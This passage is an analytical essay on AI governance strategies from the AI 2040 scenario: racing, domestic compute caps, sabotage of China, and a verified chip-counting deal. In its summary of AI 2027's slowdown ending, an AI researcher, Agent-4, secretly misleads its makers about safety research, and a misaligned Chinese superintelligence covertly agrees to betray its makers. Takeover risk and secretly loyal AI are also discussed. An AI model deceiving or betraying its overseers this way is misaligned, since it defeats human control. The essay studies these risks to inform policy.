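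The law offers some protection against a company's chief executive. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the president can require a company to put federal orders ahead of its other work. But this power doesn't protect against a president who wants the AI for himself, and he might use it to get the AI. In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher argues that people designing rules for AI should assume that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. Courts and Congress could still act against such a president, but they depend on officials and police to carry out their decisions, and in Plan D, AI does more and more of that work.

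Competition between companies is a better safeguard than the AI Futures Project suggests. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenBrain's rivals would trail it by three to nine months, but Hamamoto notes that the gap between the leading companies turned out to be two months at most. The AI Futures Project says that the winner won't have much of a lead, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences "for some months". A short lead can matter more in an intelligence explosion, though. At a research multiplier of 250, a company could do about 40 years of research at today's pace in two months. Much would depend on how quickly the leader could turn better software into weapons and factories. If that took a year, its rivals would have caught up by then. The companies might still share power among themselves, which would be better than one dictator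 but far from democracy.

Employees can refuse too. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after intense protests by the staff. The protests work because the company still needs its staff. Once AI does the research, a strike would do the company little harm, so employees lose their leverage just as the danger becomes serious. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about institutions, arguing that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts.

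A more promising safeguard would be to train the AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Outsiders would need to check that the company had done this and hadn't made the AI secretly loyal to the chief executive. They can't do that under Plan D, because they learn only what the company chooses to disclose in model cards and briefings.

### Rivals go to war

War could break out before anyone has built superintelligence, because rivals only need to believe it is coming. The first country to build it would gain an enormous economic and military advantage, and in Plan D nobody offers the others a credible promise about how America would use that advantage. A government that expects to be dominated permanently may decide to fight while it still can. Kokotajlo asks listeners to imagine being Vladimir Putin, with Russia's jobs gone to American companies and a nuclear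 arsenal that AI might learn to counter in any given month. The authors think China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would all eventually see what was happening.

They might not notice the intelligence explosion in time. Data centres on this scale are impossible to hide, but the research inside them is secret, and a year is not long for a government to notice what is happening, believe it and decide what to do. In *AI 2027*, China does so with the help of spies and a stolen copy of an earlier American model. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, while the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres.

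According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the *AI 2040* FAQ says that China's leaders don't yet appreciate superintelligence but will once the stakes are obvious. Friedman objects that they might fully understand the risks and still reach different conclusions from the authors. He is discussing a deal with America, but the point applies equally to war, since a government can recognise the danger without deciding to attack.

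Rivals would also have to believe that the American advantage would last, because a country that expects to catch up in a few months has much less reason to start a war. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese companies are well placed to follow closely behind, and that America may be no better at keeping a monopoly on superintelligence than it was at keeping one on the atomic bomb.

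War is therefore the least certain of the three outcomes, although a government could still attack because it overestimated the American lead or its own chances. *AI 2027* gives war little support, because the arms build-up in its race ending stops with a treaty. No human becomes a dictator in that ending either, so the story that the authors use to finish Plan D illustrates only the loss of control.

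### The case for racing

Supporters of the race point first to competition with China. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's warning that if America paused to work on safety, it could find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Senator Ted Cruz wants to out-innovate China and sees regulation as a burden on American developers. Some Democrats share this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration restricted chip exports to stop China from winning the race.

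There is a strong argument for racing. China will not stop just because America does. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be companies in a democracy, where courts and voters have at least some control over them. On this argument, any rule that slows those companies makes a Chinese victory more likely.

The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading American companies each believe they are a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. That guess has fit Anthropic's Dario Amodei less well since he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026.

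AI 2040 agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but it refuses to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship. In its view, a deal with China would be better than either country winning. This answer depends on Beijing accepting the deal. If Beijing would refuse, the case for racing would be much stronger, although beating China would not make the AI any easier to control.

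Safety rules that stop short of a pause are much easier to defend. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. That is a good answer to Cruz, but it doesn't address Vance's point, which was about a pause.

Supporters have more trouble explaining what happens after America wins. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what good it does to reach superintelligence first if China gets there a year or two later. If America stands by, China will have superintelligence anyway. If America uses its lead to stop China by force, it confirms the fear that might have led China to attack earlier. A supporter could reply that America would then negotiate from a position of strength. But America would be asking China to accept inspections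 after refusing to allow any itself, when China had most reason to be afraid.

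## Plan C: American companies slow down without a deal with China

In Plan C, the US still aims to reach superintelligence before China, but American companies pause along the way. A company that is three months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for three months to study the AI it has already built without falling behind.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of a second American company, three months ahead of a third and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses alone, the second company catches up in two months. To pause for longer without falling behind, it needs the second company to pause too, and after three months it also needs the third to pause. If the government makes all three pause together, the Chinese company takes eight months to catch up with the leader.

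A company that slows down uses up its lead more gradually than one that pauses. At half speed, a two-month lead lasts four months, because the rival gains only half a month on the leader each month. In general, a company moving at a fraction s of its rival's speed keeps a lead of L months for L ÷ (1 − s) months. When the rival catches up, the company is L months behind where it would have been at full speed, whatever the value of s, so it can't delay by more than L months in total without falling behind its rival.

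This calculation assumes that the leader's speed doesn't affect its rivals' speed, which is wrong if the rivals copy the leader. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that China was four to eight months behind in raw capability, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so Chinese companies would slow down too if they had nothing new to copy.

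The supplement that compares the plans describes two versions. In Plan C, the leading company slows down by at least a month and there is no domestic regulation. In Plan C+, domestic regulation leads to a slowdown of at least two months. The difference matters because the American companies are so close together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says they are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). A company that slows down alone can use only its lead over its American rivals. Plan C also depends on the leading company choosing to slow down, which the AI Futures Project doesn't expect.

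### The story in *AI 2040*

In the Plan C chapter, the US government first seeks a better outcome through talks with the AI companies, China and middle powers (countries with some influence but no leading AI programme). The talks fail over inspections of American data centres.

The American companies then grudgingly pause, and their competitors start to catch up. The companies soon resume research, now devoting about 20% of their compute to safety. That is far more than the 1% minimum in Plan D, but they are still racing, and against closer competitors. For the rest of the story, *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

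### *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending

The two endings by Kokotajlo and colleagues diverge at the committee's vote on Agent-4, the AI researcher that the safety team suspects of working against its makers. In the slowdown ending, the committee again votes 6–4, but this time to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory so they can't easily coordinate. Researchers question the copies separately, and the copies begin to slip up. A lie detector trained on their answers reveals that Agent-4 has been misleading the company, including about its safety research. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to older models.

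The president keeps America ahead by using the Defense Production Act to take computing power from the trailing American companies and sell it to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

OpenBrain then builds a new series of models. The first, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but people can control it because it reasons in English they can read. In *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, AI systems do all the coding and most of the thinking, since hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the work alone. People read the experiment reports and argue over whether each model is safe, because they don't fully trust the AI. Later models are more capable and better aligned. Safer-4 is superintelligent by April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending.

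China has its own superintelligence by then, and it is misaligned. It secretly agrees to betray its makers in return for a share of the resources in space. The two countries sign a treaty, there is no world war, and the Chinese Communist Party later falls in a bloodless coup. People become extremely rich and begin to settle the solar system. But a small committee of officials and company leaders ends up in charge of the AI that made this possible.

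The good outcomes in this ending depend on guesses that proof against Agent-4 will emerge within weeks, that the models' readable reasoning will continue to reflect their actual thinking as they improve, and that a few months will be enough for the remaining research. If any of these guesses is wrong, OpenBrain still can't control superintelligence and reaches it only slightly later than it would have in a race.

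### Why the authors think it is a bad plan

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan C to Plan D because some safety work is better than almost none, and a pause gives people a chance to notice trouble. Its main objection is that the pause is too short. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said that a government determined to beat China has to keep its rules modest, because a delay of more than a few months would lose the race.

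Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year. Researchers may have to change the basic design of their AI several times on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs for each design, and restarting any failed runs would add delays. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish even in a decade. A billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might plausibly finish in a few years, he thinks, but a company would first have to make them trustworthy before its lead ran out.

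Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and Kokotajlo says views vary widely on how long it would take. If it takes three months, Plan C could succeed completely, though the danger of power concentration would remain. The slowdown ending makes that danger worse, because the president strips OpenBrain's American rivals of their computing power to preserve the lead over China.

### From a deal with China to domestic rules

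Less than three weeks after *AI 2040* was published, Kokotajlo conceded that it might have put things in the wrong order. Richard Ngo, a critic of the scenario, had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than the race does. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he basically agreed, and that the scenario was too "DC-brained" in assuming that America can't regulate AI until other countries do. Much of the American public already wants strict rules, whatever China does. Kokotajlo now thought it would be more realistic, and better, for the United States to regulate first, watch how China responded, and propose a deal if China raced ahead.

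On 28 July 2026, AI industry employees supported this idea in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later counted over 1,300 signatures. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that at some point AI might be speeding up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

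The signatories wanted the means to slow AI down but did not ask their employers to do so immediately. On 5 August, the AI Futures Project turned their request into proposals for domestic rules. *How to pace the US frontier*, written in less than a week, offers four options, roughly in order of difficulty. The group recommends choosing the second or the third, but not both.

| Option | Example of the rule | How auditors would check it | Main weakness |
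|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to run existing models for customers | Confirm that none of it goes to training | Companies can stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff can still make models cheaper to run |
| Compute minimums | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Follow the use of compute from inside the company | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less capable |
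| Older models for AI research | AI systems that help with AI research must have finished training at least nine months earlier | Look at what each model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research | Exemptions for testing and safety work could become loopholes |
| A limit on risk | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk per month | Independent assessors with the access of an employee estimate the risk | The estimates are subjective, and companies would press for low ones |

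The compute minimums leave 5% for research that makes AI more capable. That research is hard to tell apart from safety research, since many projects are both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code of anything they count as safety work. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would be paying for research that its competitors could use too. But companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it as the details improved.

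The group thinks the risk limit would be the best option if assessors could estimate risk well. It rewards a company for anything that makes AI safer, such as using a less efficient but better understood design, and it slows companies down most when the danger is greatest. As an example, the group supposes that a takeoff at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that good regulation could cut this chance to about 40% without the US losing to China. Spread over three companies, a 40% risk comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

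That last figure is generous. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months, before even a full-speed takeoff had finished. If regulation stretched the takeoff to two and a half years, the combined risk would be about 60%, and keeping it to 40% would require a monthly limit closer to 0.6%. The group itself considers even 1% an enormous risk to allow. American aviation rules, by comparison, cap the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight hour.

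### What it would cost customers

Safety research needs computing power that companies would otherwise use to serve customers or to research more capable AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model to study which use should be cut. In the model, if companies would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed, taking the extra compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut research into more capable AI.

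So in this model, a company can get most of the available benefit without delaying any new AI systems. This result is awkward for the AI Futures Project, whose proposals move compute towards customers. But it depends on how readily compute produces useful safety knowledge. If safety research mostly needs time, as Kokotajlo believes, extra chips will not substitute for a slowdown.

### The Senate hearing and the compute cap

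By the autumn the group was concentrating on the compute minimums. One of Kokotajlo's two recommendations at the Senate hearing on 30 September was that Congress should require much more openness from AI companies (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents in which its AI agents went rogue, and had given it six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

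He also wanted companies to move computing power away from automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, according to recent estimates he cited. Cutting that share to 10%, for example, would free chips for safety work and for customers, who would pay lower prices. In July he had suggested 20% and guessed that this would slow progress by a quarter or a half, which would still leave AI improving faster than almost any earlier technology.

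A cap works only if outsiders can see how companies use their chips. On 10 November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies regularly report this use and let independent auditors check the reports. The reports would help enforce almost any slowdown rule, because a company can break most such rules by doing forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping research into more capable AI at 15% of compute. It roughly estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

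They also wrote that the year in Plan C+ would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up a more durable plan, such as Plan A or Plan S.

The closest alternative to the cap is a rule that makes companies wait before using their newest models for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post by two of the AI Futures Project's authors, rates a cap about as good as the waiting rule or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting rule has more effect later. The post favors combining the two, or otherwise pushing for whichever is politically easier.

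### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

Anthropic backed the waiting rule on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would make AI companies assess their risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous training and releases. A company would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

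His company had already voluntarily delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for research, as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median delays:

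- **A wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027:** about two months for a superhuman AI researcher, and three and a half to five months for top-expert-level AI.
- **A 14-day wait throughout takeoff:** about two weeks and four weeks respectively.
- **The six-week pretraining delay:** two to three days for dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

The last figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and commercially he may be right, but a company can lose six weeks to its competitors while postponing the danger by less than a week. The delay could still be worth having for the security work, which the model's figure doesn't measure. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models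 to safety, and that move may matter more than the training date.

Lifland welcomes much of the proposed law but disagrees with Amodei about how much a domestic slowdown can achieve. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as thinking America could manage this largely alone. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and would therefore probably require an international deal.

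### Objections to slowing down at home

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it might not bring. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress frightens them, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version. The 15% cap, published on the same day as his essay, is at least a specific proposal that people can debate.

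The most common objection is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that China might slow down too, since it also wants AI to be safe, and that America can speed up again if China gets too close. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a race might give both countries superintelligence at almost the same time. Companies that used a slowdown to improve their security could end up with a longer lead. Amodei also thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

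These are good reasons to think that a short slowdown wouldn't let China win the race, but they are less reassuring about a long one. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, and that the proposed cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. These estimates are rough, but they leave almost no margin. If China refused to negotiate, America would probably have to loosen the cap before the safety work was done.

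Antitrust law is a problem mainly for the voluntary version. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement, and companies that obey a federal limit are following the law. But in the example of the three American companies, the leader can wait longer than two months only if the second company joins in, and the two might not be able to arrange that legally. This is another reason to prefer Plan C+ to Plan C.

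Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Kokotajlo suggested that the senators test for this by checking whether progress towards automated AI research slows measurably at Anthropic and OpenAI. If it doesn't, the rules aren't really slowing the companies down. A compute cap also applies equally to every leading company, so officials would find it harder to use against one they disliked.

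The AI Futures Project now shares the suspicion about the option it favoured in August. On the group's blog, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against letting companies continue whenever they can persuade auditors that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous ones. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. This is also a persuasive criticism of the 1% limit, which relies on the same kind of judgement.

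The group still wants a pause followed by an international deal. In December, Lifland added that pausing first would show China that America is serious. American companies should resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Meanwhile, Washington would look for ways to slow China down, which is the idea behind Plan B.

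## Plan B: the United States sabotages China's AI programme

In Plan B, the United States gains time for safety work by slowing China down. Under Plan C, if all the American companies pause, a Chinese company that is eight months behind catches up in eight months. Sabotage that halves the Chinese company's speed would extend this to sixteen months, and a single six-month setback would extend it to fourteen. In both cases, the plan makes AI safer only if the Americans then slow down and use the extra time to study what they have built.

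Sabotage also achieves little if China can steal the AI it can no longer build itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would need, warns that frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Plan B therefore requires the United States to make its own AI research much more secure as well as sabotage China's.

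### From a coalition to the choice in 2031

In Hamamoto's account, the chapter opens with the president announcing an American-led coalition. Countries that join and follow the rules will get access to frontier AI and a share of its benefits. "Nations that don't will become our adversaries", the president says. The government merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the major American AI companies into one project, which the president ultimately controls.

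The merger has an advantage over Plan C. A single national project has no American rival, so it can use up its whole lead over China. It also has more chips than any of the companies had separately.

Other countries ask how they can check that America is following its own rules, but they get no satisfying answer because Washington won't let foreign inspectors into American data centres. America could still promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow other governments. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney considers a stronger version, in which America writes that ban into the rules its AI must follow and has the AI block any attempt to build a successor without it. He doubts that America would bind itself so tightly. He thinks an ordinary promise would be worth little, because nobody could hold America to it once it had an unrivalled military advantage.

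The United States and China start with cyberattacks and move on to physical sabotage. Each escalates because it fears that the other will get to superintelligence first. By 2031 the US president is under pressure to choose between escalating further towards war and handing AI systems powers that people could no longer take back. This handover could tempt the president because AI can respond to an attack faster than officials can approve a response.

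The story doesn't settle which option the president takes. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one of the authors explained that the short scenarios for plans B and S are less detailed than the main one and end ambiguously. The Plan B chapter is therefore only an argument that this pressure would build up.

### How much time sabotage might buy

The supplement that compares the plans treats Plan B as two variants. One is limited to cyber operations and supply-chain measures, and the other includes physical attacks, which military planners call kinetic. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates of how long takeoff would last in each case, from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over the world:

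| Plan | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Plan D, the race | About 1 year |
| Plan C, a slowdown by the leading company | About 1.1 years |
| Plan C+, domestic regulation and export controls without sabotage | About 1.5 years |
| Plan B, cyber and supply-chain variant | About 2 years |
| Plan B, variant with physical attacks | About 3 years |
| Plan A, a verified deal | About 6 years |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. If they are roughly right, a covert campaign against China, a nuclear power, would gain six months more than America could get from regulation and export controls. Physical attacks would gain another year, at a much higher risk of war. Even then, the total would be half the time Lifland expects from a deal.

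The story is less hopeful than the estimates because the conflict cuts the slowdown short. If the automated coder arrives in early 2030, as in the default timeline, a takeoff of two or three years would last until 2032 or 2033, but the president's crisis comes in 2031.

Physical damage also fades, because countries replace what they lose. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the stock returns to its previous size in about eleven months. Two years after the attack, the country is less than five months behind where it would have been. Its government could also reduce the effect by pooling the surviving chips in one project, as the American president does in the story. Holding a rival back for years would therefore take a lasting cut in its supply of chips or repeated attacks, which are hard to distinguish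 from a war.

### Why the authors reject it

*AI 2040* expresses "complicated feelings" about Plan B. It says that a well-executed version might allow a longer slowdown than Plan C, but would still be "significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S".

War is the most obvious danger. Rivals might attack under Plan D because they fear American domination, and under Plan B they might also want revenge for the sabotage. Plan B also removes one of China's main reasons for restraint, because it aims to stop China from following closely behind the United States. AI 2040 notes that militaries would prepare offensive options under any plan, including Plan A. But a government can keep such options in reserve for decades, whereas Plan B requires it to use them.

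The merger creates a danger inside America, because the president then controls both the only American project and the armed forces. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, since they are not much use in internal political struggles. Superintelligence would be extremely effective in those struggles as well as against foreign rivals. *America's Superintelligence Project* has a section on the chain of command. Rules about who may give the AI orders would help, but they would be hard to enforce against the president. A conflict with China would also give the government a reason to keep the project's work secret from Congress and the courts.

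AI 2040's remaining objection is that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. That would combine the dangers of Plan D with more concentrated power and earlier escalation. This objection is convincing because the two halves of the plan appeal to different people. Officials who only want to beat China would support the sabotage even if they didn't care about misaligned AI, and they would have good reason to oppose the slowdown. Once China had begun to retaliate, slowing down would look reckless even to some of the people who had wanted it. If the project were secret, outsiders also couldn't tell whether anyone was using the extra time for safety.

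In the story, the talks with China fail because America won't accept inspections. A government prepared to risk war over AI could try accepting them first. A supporter could answer that no other plan offers years of safety work if negotiation has failed, China won't stop and the American lead is only a few months. That would be a serious argument if China had refused a fair offer.

### Sabotage as a threat

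A better-known proposal uses sabotage mainly as a deterrent. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, described mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a great power that sees a rival racing for sole control of superintelligence threatens to disable the rival's project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this is already the default situation and that governments should try to make it more stable.

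MAIM and Plan B use some of the same weapons, but they give the target very different choices. MAIM relies on a threat that doesn't have to be carried out if it works. In the case that Delaney works through, America leads and China makes the threat. America can avoid an attack by slowing down, and China may accept limits on its own AI in return. Plan B begins with American attacks on China, which is behind but might catch up, so China can satisfy America only by accepting permanent inferiority.

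The two proposals also differ on how secure data centres should be. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and with less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and disrupt it without missiles. Plan B's national project would need the best protection available, because China would be trying to retaliate.

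Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives his own odds for each:

- **China would expect to lose nearly all its power** if America alone built superintelligence (about 70%).
- **China would then attack American AI**, delaying it by at least six months (about 60%, if it did expect this).
- **America would back down** rather than risk a world war (about 60%, if China did attack).

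These multiply to about 25%, his estimate of the chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI development by at least six months. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a strategy can look sensible at every step and still be unlikely to work.

Most of the dispute is about escalation. Critics argue that an attack on American soil would bring fierce retaliation, and that because AI data centres also serve the economy and the military, a limited attack could look like the start of something larger. Because AI progress is gradual, no single event marks the time to act, and the leading country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It might also dismiss the threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little.

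Defenders reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and that uncertainty makes it more careful. Defenders also expect escalation to start at a low level, with cyberattacks, which are already common between rival states. Each step would show that the attacker was serious and leave time to negotiate before the next one.

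This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it doesn't apply to Plan B. Gradual escalation gives the two sides time to make a deal only if the attacker is willing to accept one, and in Plan B America has already turned down the inspections that China would need. Delaney adds that attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. An American sabotage campaign could have the same effect.

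MAIM can't work for long without inspections either. Delaney thinks that unless each side can check that the other is holding back, both will be tempted to secretly break out first. Plan A keeps the threat to destroy data centres but makes it part of an agreement, with inspectors checking compliance.

### Where the chip controls of 2026 fit

America already limits China's access to advanced AI chips. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic credits these export controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' substantial lead in compute, but says Chinese companies are not far behind in model intelligence. The controls therefore widen or preserve the American lead, which is also the aim of sabotage in Plan B.

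Export controls still differ from sabotage, which damages what the other country already has, usually in secret. A country that refuses to sell chips is withholding its own goods under published rules. The comparison supplement rightly puts export controls under Plan C+, the version of the slowdown without sabotage. They go beyond ordinary competition, in which American companies would try to sell China as many chips as possible, but they stop well short of Plan B.

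Chinese officials could reasonably see export controls as the start of the same campaign as Plan B, since its milder variant also includes supply-chain measures. Export controls also give China a reason to stop depending on American technology. In written testimony for a House committee, Kyle Chan described limited access to compute as one reason Chinese companies concentrate on making models more efficient. He also said that China is trying to produce nearly every major part of the chip supply chain at home. If it succeeds, America will have little left to withhold, and a president who still wants to slow China down will be more likely to consider sabotage.

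America has also started to build something like Plan B's coalition. In June 2026 the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. But the White House was restricting their access to frontier AI models at the same time, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In *AI 2040*, the president offers that access as the reward for joining the coalition. Allies that have already helped with the supply chain without getting access to the models might not trust the offer.

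The main thing missing in 2026 is the slowdown. The export controls protect America's lead over China, but they don't require American companies to use any of that lead for safety. This is a mild form of what AI 2040 warns could happen under Plan B, where the government holds China back and the companies keep racing. A domestic cap on the compute used for AI research would turn some of the lead into time for safety work.

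## Plan A: the deal between the United States and China and how it is checked

Plan A begins with a president who is willing to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which the US government refuses to do in plans B and C. In the 2029 chapter, the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and offers China a deal, which China accepts. Under the deal, both countries slow down and each can check on the other.

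The two governments don't trust each other, and the deal is designed to work without trust. Astral Codex Ten says the aim is an agreement that leaves each side better off even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. A bare promise to do less research would fail that test because nobody could check it, so the deal starts with something inspectors can find and count.

### Why the deal counts chips

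AI chips are much easier to track than algorithms, which can fit in a file or in a researcher's memory. An inspector who finds one copy of an algorithm can't know how many others exist. Only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Hamamoto notes that the most advanced chips also depend on machines that print extremely fine circuits, which only one Dutch company makes. A government that wanted a secret supply of these chips would first have to build much of a chip industry in secret.

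Compute is also easy to quantify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure how many operations chips perform per second, how much memory they have and how they connect to one another. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, say that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

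A count of a country's chips shows how much AI research it could do, but not whether it is doing any. Inspectors have to find the chips and then do the harder job of checking how the owners use them.

### The first year of the deal

The deal begins by requiring the main owners of data centres and their suppliers, including the chip factories, to publish their large purchases and sales. At first the rule covers companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Analysts from many countries compare the lists. Each sale should appear in both the seller's and the buyer's records, so a company that wants to hide a purchase also needs its supplier to lie. Within a year, the accounts cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute.

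Each country also sends inspectors to the other's data centres and factories. In Astral Codex Ten's version, factories may ship chips only to licensed customers, and both countries move their existing chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side can audit. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

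Meanwhile, companies stop all new training. The public can keep using existing models, and each country fits devices in the other's data centres to confirm that they are only running those models. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The data centres under construction in the scenario cost twice the US military budget, so this is a very small expense by comparison.

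The deal then grows into the Consortium, which most of the world has joined by the end of 2029. It is meant to include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can verify what it is doing. There is no global regulator. Members other than the United States and China follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

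Alexander thinks the deal could work without these other members, since they couldn't do much with AI on their own. That underrates Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose factories and machines the inspectors would have to watch. He assumes the United States and China could simply tell such countries what to do.

### How much compute could stay hidden

In the story, investigators can't trace about 1% of the compute sold. Most of it went through smugglers who kept no customer records, or consists of chips their owners have retired. Analysts later find half of the missing compute in data centres they identify from satellite images. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

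Hamamoto puts the 0.001% threshold at about 2,800 H100-equivalents, and the other amounts can be calculated from that figure, if past sales are a fair measure of the world's stock of AI chips.

| Quantity | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the accounts | 0.001% | 2,800 |
| World total | 100% | 280 million |
| Untraced at first | 1% | 2.8 million |
| Untraced after the satellite search | 0.5% | 1.4 million |

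AI 2040 puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 280 million is plausible for later that year. A holding just under the threshold would not be counted, but a government would need 500 of them to hide 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the team expects the two countries to be able to locate 98.5% of existing chips. If this means 98.5% of the world total, 4.2 million H100-equivalents would be missing, three times as many as go untraced in the story. But he also applies the figure to China's chips alone, which would leave far fewer missing. The story's 1% measures something different, the share of sales that the records don't account for, so the two figures shouldn't be combined.

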